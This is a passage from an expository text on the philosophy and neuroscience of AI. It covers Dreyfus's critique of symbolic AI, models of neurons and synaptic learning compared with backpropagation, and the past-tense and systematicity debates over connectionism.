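The organiser of the 1967 match, Seymour Papert of MIT, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work because Dreyfus himself could not imagine how one would. He also dismissed Dreyfus's explanation of why computers could play draughts but not chess as muddled. Dreyfus had pointed out that draughts has forced captures and few kinds of move, so a program can look as many as twenty moves ahead, whereas the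 possibilities in chess multiply too fast. This difference is real but one of degree, and faster machines with better ways of discarding bad moves could overcome it.

### Four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus asked why AI researchers remained so optimistic when progress had slowed. He thought that they were taking four assumptions for granted:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works in separate steps, with something equivalent to on/off switches.
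- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can take a formal shape, as a set of logical relations.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

Dreyfus thought that biology had already made the biological assumption out of date. A neuron's spike is all-or-nothing, but if the brain relies on the rate of spikes, it may work more like an analogue device, which uses continuous quantities instead of separate symbols. He added that even a digital brain would not vindicate programs like Newell and Simon's, because such a brain might be a huge network of randomly connected neurons, with no sequence of rules that anyone could write out as a flow chart.

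His case against the psychological assumption rests on the difference between describing a process and explaining it. The stones on a gravel path look smaller and closer together with distance, and the brain uses this change to judge depth. Fodor described the brain as computing the rate of change, and concluded that everything the nervous system does is a sequence of elementary operations. *What Computers Can't Do* compares this process to a slide rule, which gives a square root without the steps a digital computer would take. Fodor could still be right about the brain, but he needed more evidence than the fact that a mathematician would calculate the answer in steps.

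The epistemological assumption is harder to refute, because it is only that formal rules could reproduce what people do, even if people don't follow rules themselves. The success of physics and linguistics encouraged researchers. Dreyfus replied that physical laws don't supply rules for meaningful action, and that a grammar describes which sentences are correct, not how people use them in a particular situation. His objection is strong if the formal rules have to be statements about the task, such as how close something must be to count as "near", but much weaker if they can be rules of arithmetic, as in Karpathy's name generator.

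Danger in chess illustrates Dreyfus's objection to the ontological assumption. In the RAND report, he points out that whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether there is a threat of checkmate, and that some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He thought any attempt to program precise definitions of all these factors would be circular.

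Computers can often deal with this kind of circle, however. Suppose x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, so calculating each value requires the other. A program can start by guessing 0 for both, put the guesses into the formulas, and then repeat the step with the results. This gives 1 for both, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the values approach the correct answer, 2. Not every set of interdependent quantities converges like this, but interdependence alone doesn't make them impossible to compute.

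Dreyfus was surely right in his more modest conclusion that the four assumptions were hypotheses, which researchers had to test by seeing whether their programs worked.

### Bodies and situations

Dreyfus also gave an account of how people manage without rules, which he took largely from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In *What Computers Can't Do* he writes that a person experiences objects as "already interrelated and full of meaning". He denied that people start with neutral facts and then work out which of them matter. Someone in a burning building, for example, sees a door as a way out without first considering its height and colour.

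What a person notices depends partly on what they need, and people do not always know their needs beforehand. Dreyfus describes people who feel vaguely dissatisfied and discover what they wanted only when something relieves the feeling. A programmer cannot enter a goal like this as data. What a person notices also depends on having a body, which deals with its surroundings through skills that the person has never analysed. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why an artificial agent with a body could not be built from components enough like a human being's, but he doubted that it could be done with a digital computer.

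Turing had been much less worried about bodies. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate with each other. Her case shows that a person can learn to think well without sight or hearing, but she could still touch, move and feel hunger, so it is weak evidence about a mind with no body.

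Some roboticists came to share Dreyfus's interest in bodies. According to New Scientist's *Body conscious* (2011), Rodney Brooks of MIT argued in the 1980s that starting with complex abilities was backwards when nobody could build a machine that avoided bumping into walls. His six-legged robot Genghis, from 1989, crossed unfamiliar ground without a central control system, because the changing forces on its sensors steered its next movements.

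In the same article, Rolf Pfeifer, an AI researcher at the University of Zurich, said that the idea of formalising human expertise in logical rules "turned out to be a fundamentally wrong assumption". He gives no argument for this in the article, so the claim's weight comes from his experience in the field and the record of systems like Cyc. His criticism applies only to logical rules for expertise, not to other kinds of program.

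New Scientist's main example, Animat, illustrates the same distinction. Animat was a virtual rat at Boston University, with models of neurons for colour vision, movement and anxiety. Its designers made it dislike water and put it in a virtual pool with a hidden platform. It swam for an hour without finding the platform on the first trial, found it after 45 minutes on the second and much sooner on the third, and swam straight to it on the fourth. Max Versace, one of its creators, said there were "no rules, per se", but the rat, its neurons and the pool were all software. Four trials in one pool can't show how far this approach would go, but they do show that a digital computer learned a route to a goal without anyone programming the route.

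### Five stages of skill

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later described how rules might drop out as people learn. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) sets out five stages, which are easy to follow in the case of driving:

1. A novice follows rules that require no experience, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. An advanced beginner also notices things that are hard to define, such as the sound of an engine that needs a higher gear.
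3. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as getting somewhere quickly, and uses it to decide what to pay attention to.
4. A proficient driver on a wet bend feels at once that he is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
5. An expert slows down by the right amount without deciding anything.

If this is right, interviewing experts for their rules is a mistake, because experts who are pressed for rules give the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use.

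The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own. This suggests that strong players don't need much conscious calculation to play well at speed, though the test involved only one player.

An expert's speed and difficulty explaining his skill don't show that he has no rules. Some psychologists, notably John Anderson, have proposed that practice turns stated instructions into automatic if-then procedures, which run quickly and outside awareness. An expert who used such procedures would also act fast and struggle to explain himself.

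A program can also match an expert's results without using the expert's method. MYCIN could match specialists even if they did not think in anything like its rules. The Dreyfus brothers' stages better explain why such programs were hard to write than how well they could perform once written.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

Neural networks seemed to avoid much of this criticism. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the researchers who built these networks took learning as their model of intelligence and used statistics, while Newell and Simon's side took problem solving as theirs and used logic. The brothers had far more sympathy for neural networks, which fitted their view that people can act skilfully without a theory of what they are doing.

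Hubert Dreyfus still had doubts about neural networks. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) describes an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the first photographs but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on days with different weather from those without, and the network had learned to detect shadows in the forest instead of tanks. The story may be a legend, as nobody seems to have traced the original experiment, but networks can learn the wrong feature in this way.

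Wittgenstein's pupil had much the same difficulty. Any set of examples fits more than one pattern, and the learner has to continue in the way the teacher intended. Dreyfus thought that people agree about what counts as similar because they have similar bodies, needs and ways of life. A network without these might generalise in ways that people would find stupid. This objection is more promising than the one about rules, because researchers can test it by giving a trained network examples unlike those it has seen.

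### From written rules to machines in general

As an argument against thinking machines, the case so far comes to something like this:

1. Skilled people mostly act without consulting rules.
2. Nobody can write down rules that would reproduce everything they do.
3. A digital computer can do only what somebody has written rules for.
4. So no digital computer can do everything that skilled people do.

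The first premise is plausible, though unconscious rules remain possible. The second has good support from past attempts to write common-sense rules by hand. The conclusion also depends on the third, which is false, as Karpathy's name generator and Animat both show.

A critic could make the conclusion follow by replacing the third premise with the stronger claim that no digital computer can acquire, by learning or by copying a brain, the abilities that people cannot write down. But that claim needs its own evidence, which the regress of rules, tacit knowledge and the example of faulty traffic lights do not provide.

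Dreyfus saw part of this problem in 1965, when he allowed that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain. He objected that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take too long. That objection applies to copying a brain in great chemical detail, but not to a program that learns to translate or play chess without copying one.

His views about the body might supply the missing premise, but only for some abilities, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a body. A critic who relies on the body has to say which kinds of thinking depend on it and show that training cannot make up for its absence.

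## What neurons do: signals, timing and learning

Some critics think computers lack something that the body provides, while others point to the neuron, a living cell far more complicated than the units of an artificial network. Whether this extra complexity matters depends on what it does, and the easiest way to find out is to start with the simplest model of a neuron and add the features it leaves out.

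### The neuron as a logic gate

The simplest model comes from McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They made five assumptions:

- A neuron either fires or does not.
- It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at about the same time, whatever their position and whatever the neuron did before.
- The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
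- An active inhibitory synapse always stops the neuron from firing.
- The connections never change.

The fixed number is the neuron's threshold. Suppose two other neurons each have one synapse on it. With a threshold of 2, the neuron fires only if both of them fire, so it computes AND. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. If the second neuron's synapse is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the receiving neuron computes "the first but not the second".

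McCulloch and Pitts used such parts to explain an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel warm, but a longer touch feels cold. Time in their net moves in steps of one synaptic delay. The heat neuron fires if the skin's heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two. The cold neuron fires if the cold receptor was active in both of the last two steps. A one-step touch of cold therefore makes only the heat neuron fire, while a longer touch makes the cold neuron fire first.

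McCulloch and Pitts noted that other nets could produce the same illusion if the receptors worked differently. Their net fits what people feel, but that does not show that anyone's nerves are wired this way.

They also knew that real thresholds vary continuously and that learning changes the brain. They argued that any net with changing parts has an equivalent with fixed parts, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Matthew Cobb's description of the model as "complete rubbish" is fair if the model is meant as anatomy, but its result about what simple on/off units can compute still holds.

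### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", means one input or the other but not both. A hall light with a switch at each end works like this. If the light is off, flipping one switch turns it on, but flipping both leaves it off.

Take a unit with two inputs, weighted by w₁ and w₂, that fires if their total is at least a threshold t. To compute XOR, Humphrys, in *Single-layer Neural Networks (Perceptrons)*, shows that it would have to satisfy four conditions:

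- With neither input on, it stays silent, so 0 < t.
- With only the first on, it fires, so w₁ ≥ t.
- With only the second on, it fires, so w₂ ≥ t.
- With both on, it stays silent, so w₁ + w₂ < t.

The second and third conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t is more than t, which contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works. According to *The XOR Problem*, a single unit can compute all 16 possible logical functions of two inputs except XOR and its opposite.

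Three units can compute XOR, though. The first computes OR and excites the third, while the second computes AND and inhibits the third. McCulloch and Pitts had already proved that their nets could compute any logical expression, such as XOR, that is false when all its inputs are off. The limit applies only to a single unit or a single layer of units.

### Von Neumann's doubts

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers, accepted the logic-gate picture as a first approximation. But in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), he doubted that real neurons were so simple.

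A neuron may have hundreds of synapses, and von Neumann thought that its response might depend on where the active ones are as well as how many there are. In that case the brain's basic working part would be more like the synapse than the neuron, and the number of parts would be 10 to 100 times higher. Incoming spikes add up if they arrive within a short period of each other, though the limits of that period may not be sharp. Von Neumann also pointed out that spikes cause continuous processes, such as the secretion of a chemical, which can set off more spikes. The nervous system might therefore be partly digital and partly analogue.

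Von Neumann's most interesting doubt was about how precisely nerves represent numbers. Many nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually between 50 and 200 times a second. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron that fires faster the more the body stretches. Von Neumann estimated that such a code is accurate to only two or three decimal digits. He would have expected a computer doing comparable work to need ten or twelve, because small errors grow in a long calculation.

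In exchange, the code is reliable. If one spike out of 100 goes missing, the message changes by 1 percent. A computer writes 100 as 1100100, and if it loses the first digit, the number becomes 36. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must use methods with fewer steps in a row than ordinary mathematics. The retina, for instance, reorganises an image in three successive synapses.

He also wrote that no known computing machine could work reliably at such low precision. That is no longer true, because engineers now routinely run large neural networks with weights stored in eight bits or fewer, about the precision he attributed to nerves.

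### How a spike comes about

A resting neuron has a voltage of around −70 millivolts (mV) across its outer membrane. Excitatory inputs push the voltage towards zero. If the voltage rises far enough, channels in the membrane open, charged sodium atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond (ms). This pulse, called a spike, travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses.

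One neuron's spikes all have roughly the same shape, so the shape can carry no information. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, part of an online textbook, therefore reduces each spike to a moment in time and describes only the voltage between spikes. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the membrane stores charge and slowly leaks it, like a bucket with a small hole:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

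V is the voltage, V_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance to the leak. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to rest, and the second pushes it up. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

Suppose that τ is 20 ms, R·I is a steady 20 mV and the threshold is 15 mV above rest. Starting from rest, the voltage after t milliseconds is

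V − V_rest = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)).

This reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) has fallen to 0.25, so t = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 ms. If the voltage then returns to rest and the current continues, the neuron fires about 36 times a second. If R·I rises to 30 mV, it fires every 14 ms, or about 72 times a second. If R·I is 14 mV, it never fires, because the leak cancels the current before the voltage reaches 15 mV. The model turns a continuous quantity into a rate of identical pulses, much as von Neumann described.

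An ordinary computer can solve the equation approximately in small steps. Each 1 ms step raises the voltage by one twentieth of the gap between its present value and 20 mV above rest. Starting from rest, the voltage reaches 1 mV above rest, then 1.95 mV, then about 2.85 mV, and passes 15 mV on the 28th step. Some simulations of a whole fly brain use neurons this simple.

The model simplifies even the neuron's voltage. It assumes that inputs simply add up, and according to Neuromatch's course materials, the model's voltage changes much more slowly near the threshold than a real neuron's does. Many real neurons also fire less often as a steady current continues, or fire in bursts, but the basic version of the model does neither.

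### Timing and noise

Because the membrane leaks, the model neuron is sensitive to timing. Suppose that each of two incoming spikes immediately raises the voltage by 8 mV, and the threshold is still 15 mV above rest. If the spikes arrive together, they raise the voltage by 16 mV and the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 ms apart, the first contribution has shrunk to about 4.9 mV when the second arrives, and the total of 12.9 mV is too low. The neuron fires only if the gap is less than about 2.7 ms. It therefore detects spikes that arrive nearly together, which an average firing rate would not show.

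Some animals depend on very precise timing. A barn owl locates a mouse in the dark partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, and it can detect differences of around ten millionths of a second. In other parts of the nervous system, the rate of firing seems to carry most of the information. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much exact timing matters in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

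Real neurons are also noisy. At many synapses, an arriving spike often releases no chemical signal. Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, argue that such irregularities are useful and that engineers are wrong to treat them as flaws. The leaky model shows how this could be true for one kind of noise. Without noise, a steady input of 14 mV never makes the model neuron fire. Random jolts of a few millivolts will sometimes carry it over the threshold, and more often at 14 mV than at 10, so noise can help a neuron signal how strong a weak input is. Feng and Du go much further and credit noise with creativity, but the evidence for that is thin.

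### Dendrites

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. The leaky model treats the neuron as a single point, so it leaves out the position of synapses, which von Neumann asked about. *Local processors*, a review of dendrites in brains and AI, describes how these branches, which neuroscientists used to think of as passive cables, can produce spikes of their own, larger than the sum of their inputs.

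Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, looked for these in slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They placed one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in a dendrite, injected current and recorded the voltage at both places.

The dendrites produced an unfamiliar kind of spike that depended on calcium. An ordinary spike is about the same size however strong the input is, but these spikes were largest when the current was just enough to trigger them, and shrank as it increased. On average across 12 dendrites, a current 39 percent above the trigger level cut the spike to little more than a third of its full size.

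A response like this is suited to computing XOR, because one input can produce a large spike while two together are too strong and produce a small one. The researchers tested this in a computer model of the neuron, not in the tissue. In the model, either of two groups of 25 synapses set off a large dendritic spike on its own, but both together set off a much smaller one. By their account, the cell body computes OR, so XOR describes the dendrite's response and not the neuron's output.

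The slices give more limited support. Dendritic spikes triggered spikes at the cell body in 17 of 37 cells, and in 4 cells a stronger current into the dendrite made the cell body fire less. Matthew Larkum, the study's senior researcher, said in an article from ECN Berlin that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species, and that information is missing about how they work when the whole brain is active.

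In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) used computer models of three human neurons to test whether the effect could survive more realistic input. When each synapse became active at its own random times, the cell body fired for either group of inputs alone but not for both together. When all the synapses in a group became active at the same instant, the effect broke down. This suggests that experimenters should stagger the inputs when they test the effect in tissue, but it is not independent evidence that human neurons compute XOR, because the models' equation for the dendritic spike came from Gidon and colleagues.

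Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. They trained networks to predict the output of model neurons from their inputs. A single hidden unit could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron. For a detailed model of a large neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, one hidden layer was enough when the model lacked NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane is already excited. With those receptors included, the network needed seven layers. The later journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, gives a range of five to eight layers.

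The networks imitated a computer model of a neuron, although Quanta Magazine presents the result as what a network needs to match a biological one. The number of layers also depends on the kind of network and on the demand for millisecond accuracy. The result is good evidence that a neuron with active dendrites does more than a single artificial unit, but it does not show how much of that extra capacity the brain uses when it thinks.

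### Neuromodulators and glia

Most synapses act within milliseconds on one receiving cell. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, spread more widely and act over seconds to minutes. They can change how easily neurons fire and how readily synapses strengthen or weaken, so the same circuit can respond differently when an animal is alert than when it is drowsy. Srikanth Ramaswamy called them "the master switches in the brain". The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that he would have no idea where to put such effects in a neural network.

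A programmer could represent a simple version of neuromodulation with one number that multiplies many weights or alters a learning rate. Ramaswamy's team proposed in 2025 that such signals could help artificial networks keep learning as the brain does. Representing neuromodulation more fully is harder because there are many neuromodulators, and the same one can have different effects on different cells.

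The brain also contains about as many glia as neurons. Glia do not send ordinary spikes, and textbooks long described them mainly as support cells. In one experiment, Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues put young zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming got them nowhere. Activity built up in star-shaped glia called astrocytes as the attempts failed, and the fish then gave up for a while. When the researchers interfered with these cells, the fish were less likely to give up. Glia can therefore help control behaviour, at least in fish, but how much they contribute to human reasoning is unknown.

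### How synapses change

McCulloch and Pitts left learning out of their basic model, but brains change their connections throughout life, an ability called plasticity. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. People often shorten this to "neurons that fire together, wire together", which leaves out that the first neuron must fire before the second.

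Order matters in spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. The standard formula for the change in the strength of the synapse, Δw, is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive,

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is negative.

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. If both maximum changes are 1 percent and both time constants are 20 ms, the synapse strengthens by about 0.6 percent when the sender fires 10 ms before the receiver. It weakens by the same amount when the sender fires 10 ms after the receiver, too late to have contributed to its spike. At a gap of 100 ms, the synapse's strength hardly changes.

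The classic evidence comes from living cells outside the body. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo repeatedly paired spikes in rat neurons grown in a dish. They found that changes in the synapses depended on which neuron fired first, when the spikes came within about 20 ms of each other. But many such experiments used more calcium than the fluid in a living brain contains. Yanis Inglebert and colleagues reported in 2020 that, at natural calcium levels in slices of rat brain, pairing single spikes at a low rate no longer strengthened synapses. Faster firing or bursts of spikes could restore the effect. The formula therefore describes some experiments well but is probably too simple to be a general law of learning.

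It also works poorly for events that are seconds apart. A rat that finds food at the end of a corridor needs to connect the food with the turn it took earlier. With a time constant of 20 ms, the formula gives a change too small to matter when the events are one second apart.

Behavioural-timescale plasticity can cover such gaps. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described it in 2017 in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Some neurons there, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. As mice ran on a treadmill, a single plateau potential, a long surge of voltage in a neuron's dendrites, could turn that neuron into a place cell that fired on later laps at roughly the spot where the surge had occurred. The surge strengthened synapses that were active within several seconds before or after it, even if they had not helped to make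 the neuron fire.

A common explanation is that an active synapse leaves a temporary chemical trace, and the plateau potential turns any remaining traces into lasting changes. If the trace fades with a time constant of one second, about 37 percent of it remains one second after the synapse was active.

In 2025 Antoine Madar, Mark Sheffield and colleagues compared computer models of both rules with recordings from mice exploring familiar and new tracks. The behavioural-timescale rule better explained how the cells' preferred spots shifted from lap to lap. The researchers inferred this link to a particular rule from the models, not from the recordings alone.

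One neuron may use several learning rules. Feng and Du discuss experiments that tracked individual synapses in mice and found that different branches of the same neuron followed different rules. William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues published such a study of mice learning a movement in 2025. On some branches, synapses strengthened when they were active together with the neuron's own spikes. On others, strengthening depended more on activity at neighbouring synapses, whether or not the neuron fired.

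### What backpropagation needs to know

All these rules are local, meaning that a synapse can change using signals available in or near its own neuron. Early artificial networks also had a local rule. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958, learned by comparing its answer with the correct one. It raised the weights of the inputs that were on if it had failed to fire when it should have, and lowered them if it had fired when it should not have. Humphrys notes that Rosenblatt proved this method eventually succeeds whenever a single layer can do the task.

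The rule doesn't cover units in the middle of a network, because nobody has a correct answer for them. Backpropagation solves this, and a network with one middle unit shows what it requires. An input x passes through a weight w₁ to the middle unit, then through a weight w₂ to the output, so the output is x × w₁ × w₂. If x is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, the output is 1. If it should have been 3, the error is 1 − 3 = −2.

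With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation changes the weights as follows:

- w₂ changes by −0.1 × error × the middle unit's activity = −0.1 × (−2) × 0.5 = +0.1.
- w₁ changes by −0.1 × error × w₂ × x = −0.1 × (−2) × 2 × 1 = +0.4.

The new weights are 2.1 and 0.9, and the output rises to 1.89. The change to w₁ depends on w₂, a weight elsewhere in the network. If w₂ had been −2, raising the output would have required lowering w₁. A computer program can look up w₂. The brain has no known mechanism for carrying information about a synapse's strength back to an earlier synapse, and in a deep network each synapse would need information about many later ones.

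Another difficulty is that axons normally carry spikes in one direction, so errors would need a return route with matching connection strengths. Neurons would also have to keep a record of their earlier activity until the error arrived, while new signals kept coming in.

Feng and Du give a different reason, that the brain has no central teacher to supply explicit errors. This is less convincing, because a brain can predict what it will see or hear and compare the prediction with what happens, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. The more serious problem is getting the right part of the error to each synapse.

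Researchers have proposed several ways for a brain to get some of the benefits of backpropagation without running it literally.

A neuromodulator such as dopamine could broadcast a signal to many synapses at once, indicating whether things went better or worse than expected, and the synapses with a trace of recent activity would change. Learning this way needs very little information, but it is slow in a large network because one signal cannot distinguish the synapses that helped from those that were active by chance.

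**Random feedback.** Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that artificial networks can learn when errors return through fixed random weights. In the example, a fixed number would replace w₂ in the rule for w₁. If that number is −1, w₁ at first moves the wrong way. Eventually w₁ and the middle unit's activity become negative. Then w₂ also falls below zero, matching the sign of the feedback weight, and the output can reach 3.

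In predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, connections between neurons run both ways. The correct answer or a new observation shifts the network's activity, which then settles into a new pattern. Each synapse changes strength based on differences in the activity near it.

Feedback about errors could arrive at a neuron's upper dendrites while ordinary input arrives lower down. The neuron could then use the feedback to guide learning without confusing it with the input.

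These proposals mostly rest on computer models. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several biologically motivated methods did much worse than backpropagation on large image-recognition tasks. A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came close to backpropagation's performance by letting the network learn its feedback weights instead of leaving them random. So a learning method can work well without copying weights, though this doesn't show that brains use such a method.

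Some evidence from animals suggests that neurons receive signals more specific than a general reward. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues rewarded mice for raising the activity of some neurons in the cortex and lowering that of others. Signals in a neuron's dendrites differed depending on which group the neuron was in. A good substitute for backpropagation would need this kind of information, but the finding does not identify the algorithm the brain uses.

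### Which differences change what can be computed

McCulloch and Pitts stated that a net with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine. A computer can still simulate such a net with dendrites or a more complicated threshold added, if a program can calculate what they do. The models of Gidon, Li and Beniaguev are programs of this kind.

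Loops change what a network can compute. A network with no loops and no separate memory can respond only to a limited stretch of the past, so it cannot keep a light on for ever after an alarm rings once. A neuron that excites itself can do this, because each spike triggers the next. Brains are full of loops, but engineers can also build them into artificial networks, or have a program store results and read them later.

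Dendrites mainly change how many parts a task needs. XOR takes three simple units, or perhaps one suitable dendrite. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares the two designs fairly by giving them the same number of weights. A layer of eight simple units with eight inputs has 64 weights. A layer of four neurons with four inputs and four dendrites each also has 64, but it sends only four signals instead of eight. That could save time and energy, although simple units could still do the same tasks.

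Continuous voltages and noise do not clearly give the brain an advantage over a computer either. A program rounds its numbers, but it can keep more digits than von Neumann thought nerves could carry, and it can add random variation. It may fail to reproduce the exact spikes a brain produced on a given occasion, but the same brain would not repeat them exactly.

Speed matters in practice even when it doesn't affect what can be computed in principle. Von Neumann estimated that the electronic parts of the 1950s were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, which make up for this by working in huge numbers at once. A serial computer with enough memory for the intermediate results can do parallel work one piece at a time, but it can be too slow for tasks such as catching a ball.

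A learning rule affects whether a network finds good weights and how much experience it needs. One plateau potential can give a mouse's neuron a new preferred place, whereas Karpathy's name generator needed 1,000 rounds of training. A different rule might have trained the same network faster. Most chatbots stop changing their weights once training ends, so anything they pick up later has to be kept in the text they are reading or in some other store. This is one reason continual learning remains a problem for AI.

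## How networks without written rules come to behave as if they had them

In both brains and artificial networks, learning only adjusts the strength of connections. It never writes out an instruction such as "add -ed for the past", yet children and trained networks both end up behaving much as if they had one. It is hard to tell from their behavior alone whether they have acquired a rule, but researchers can also examine the inside of an artificial network.

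### The past-tense debate

Children learn the English past tense in roughly three stages. They start with a few common past tenses, such as "went" and "came", and usually get them right. Later, when they know many more verbs, they begin to say "goed" and "comed", even though they used to say the correct forms. They will also say "ricked" if an experimenter invents the verb "rick". Eventually they use both regular and irregular forms correctly. Many researchers took the errors in the second stage as evidence that children had discovered a rule and were applying it too widely.

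Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), described an artificial network that went through similar stages without containing a rule for the past tense. It had 460 input units and 460 output units, with a weight between every input and every output. Each unit stood for a combination of sound features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. The network received the sound of a verb and produced the features of its past tense. Whenever an output unit was wrong, Rosenblatt's perceptron rule adjusted the weights leading to it. The network had no middle units, so it did not need backpropagation.

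The researchers first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each. They then added 410 more verbs, mostly regular, and ran another 190 rounds. The network immediately got worse at the irregular verbs it had just learned. For about 20 rounds it favoured forms like "gived" over "gave". Then it slowly recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

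A smaller network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. When trained on only the exception and one regular pattern, the network learned them as two unrelated facts. Rumelhart and McClelland then trained it on all 18 patterns. Seventeen of them pushed the shared weights towards swapping, and the network started to swap the exception too. It took hundreds of rounds for the weights from units 1 and 4 to change enough that the network got the exception right without getting similar patterns wrong. "Gived" came about in the same way, because "give" shared its weights with hundreds of regular verbs.

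Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the network on 86 verbs it had never seen. It produced "clung" for "cling" and "wept" for "weep", along with childlike errors such as "digged" and "catched". For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was among its strong responses. They compared the past tense to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, not from a rule stored in the wax.

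### Pinker and Prince's objections

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince judged the same results much more harshly. For 24 of the 72 new regular verbs, the network gave either no strong response or at least one strong wrong one. It produced "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured", and gave no clear answer for "jump", whose past tense adults form without difficulty.

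They traced this failure to the lack of a variable, a placeholder that can stand for any verb stem. The rule "stem plus -d" applies to a verb whatever it sounds like. The network had only learned what to do with particular sounds, so it could fail on a verb whose sounds were rare in its training examples or had appeared in conflicting ones. It also could not distinguish "ring" from "wring", which have different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung", because the verbs sound the same and the network received only sound as input.

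Pinker and Prince also argued that errors like "goed" do not favour networks over rules. They sketched a learner that guesses rules from examples, strengthens each rule as more examples fit it, and lets the rules compete. That learner would go through a "goed" stage too. The network's errors came when they did partly because Rumelhart and McClelland had added 410 verbs at once. They accepted that this exaggerated what happens to a child, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

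These objections were good ones against one small network but weaker against networks in general, and Pinker and Prince later wrote that they had never claimed it was impossible in principle for such networks to learn the rule. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a more modern network, with middle layers, learned the regular past tense almost perfectly and applied it to new verbs. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues found that networks of this kind matched people's judgements about invented verbs less closely than it had seemed, and that the match varied from one training run to the next.

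A network can learn the past tense without anyone writing the rule, but it is less clear that children learn it the same way. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, describe the evidence that would settle this. If people have a separate rule system, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule while sparing memory for irregular verbs. Their network account predicts the opposite on each point. Looking back on the debate after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut wrote that it was not clear who had won.

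### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general argument against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind in terms of networks. They pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built out of symbols as sentences are built out of words, because the same three parts can be combined in either order. Logic depends on such parts too. "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" implies that Mary went to the store, and the same step works for any two statements joined by "and".

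A network could have one unit for John as the person with a feeling, another for Mary as the object of a feeling, and so on, plus units for loving and hating. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then turn on exactly the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". The network could instead have a separate unit for every combination, such as "John as the lover of Mary". With 1,000 people and 100 verbs, that takes 100 million units for the simplest sentences alone, whereas a language needs only 1,100 words.

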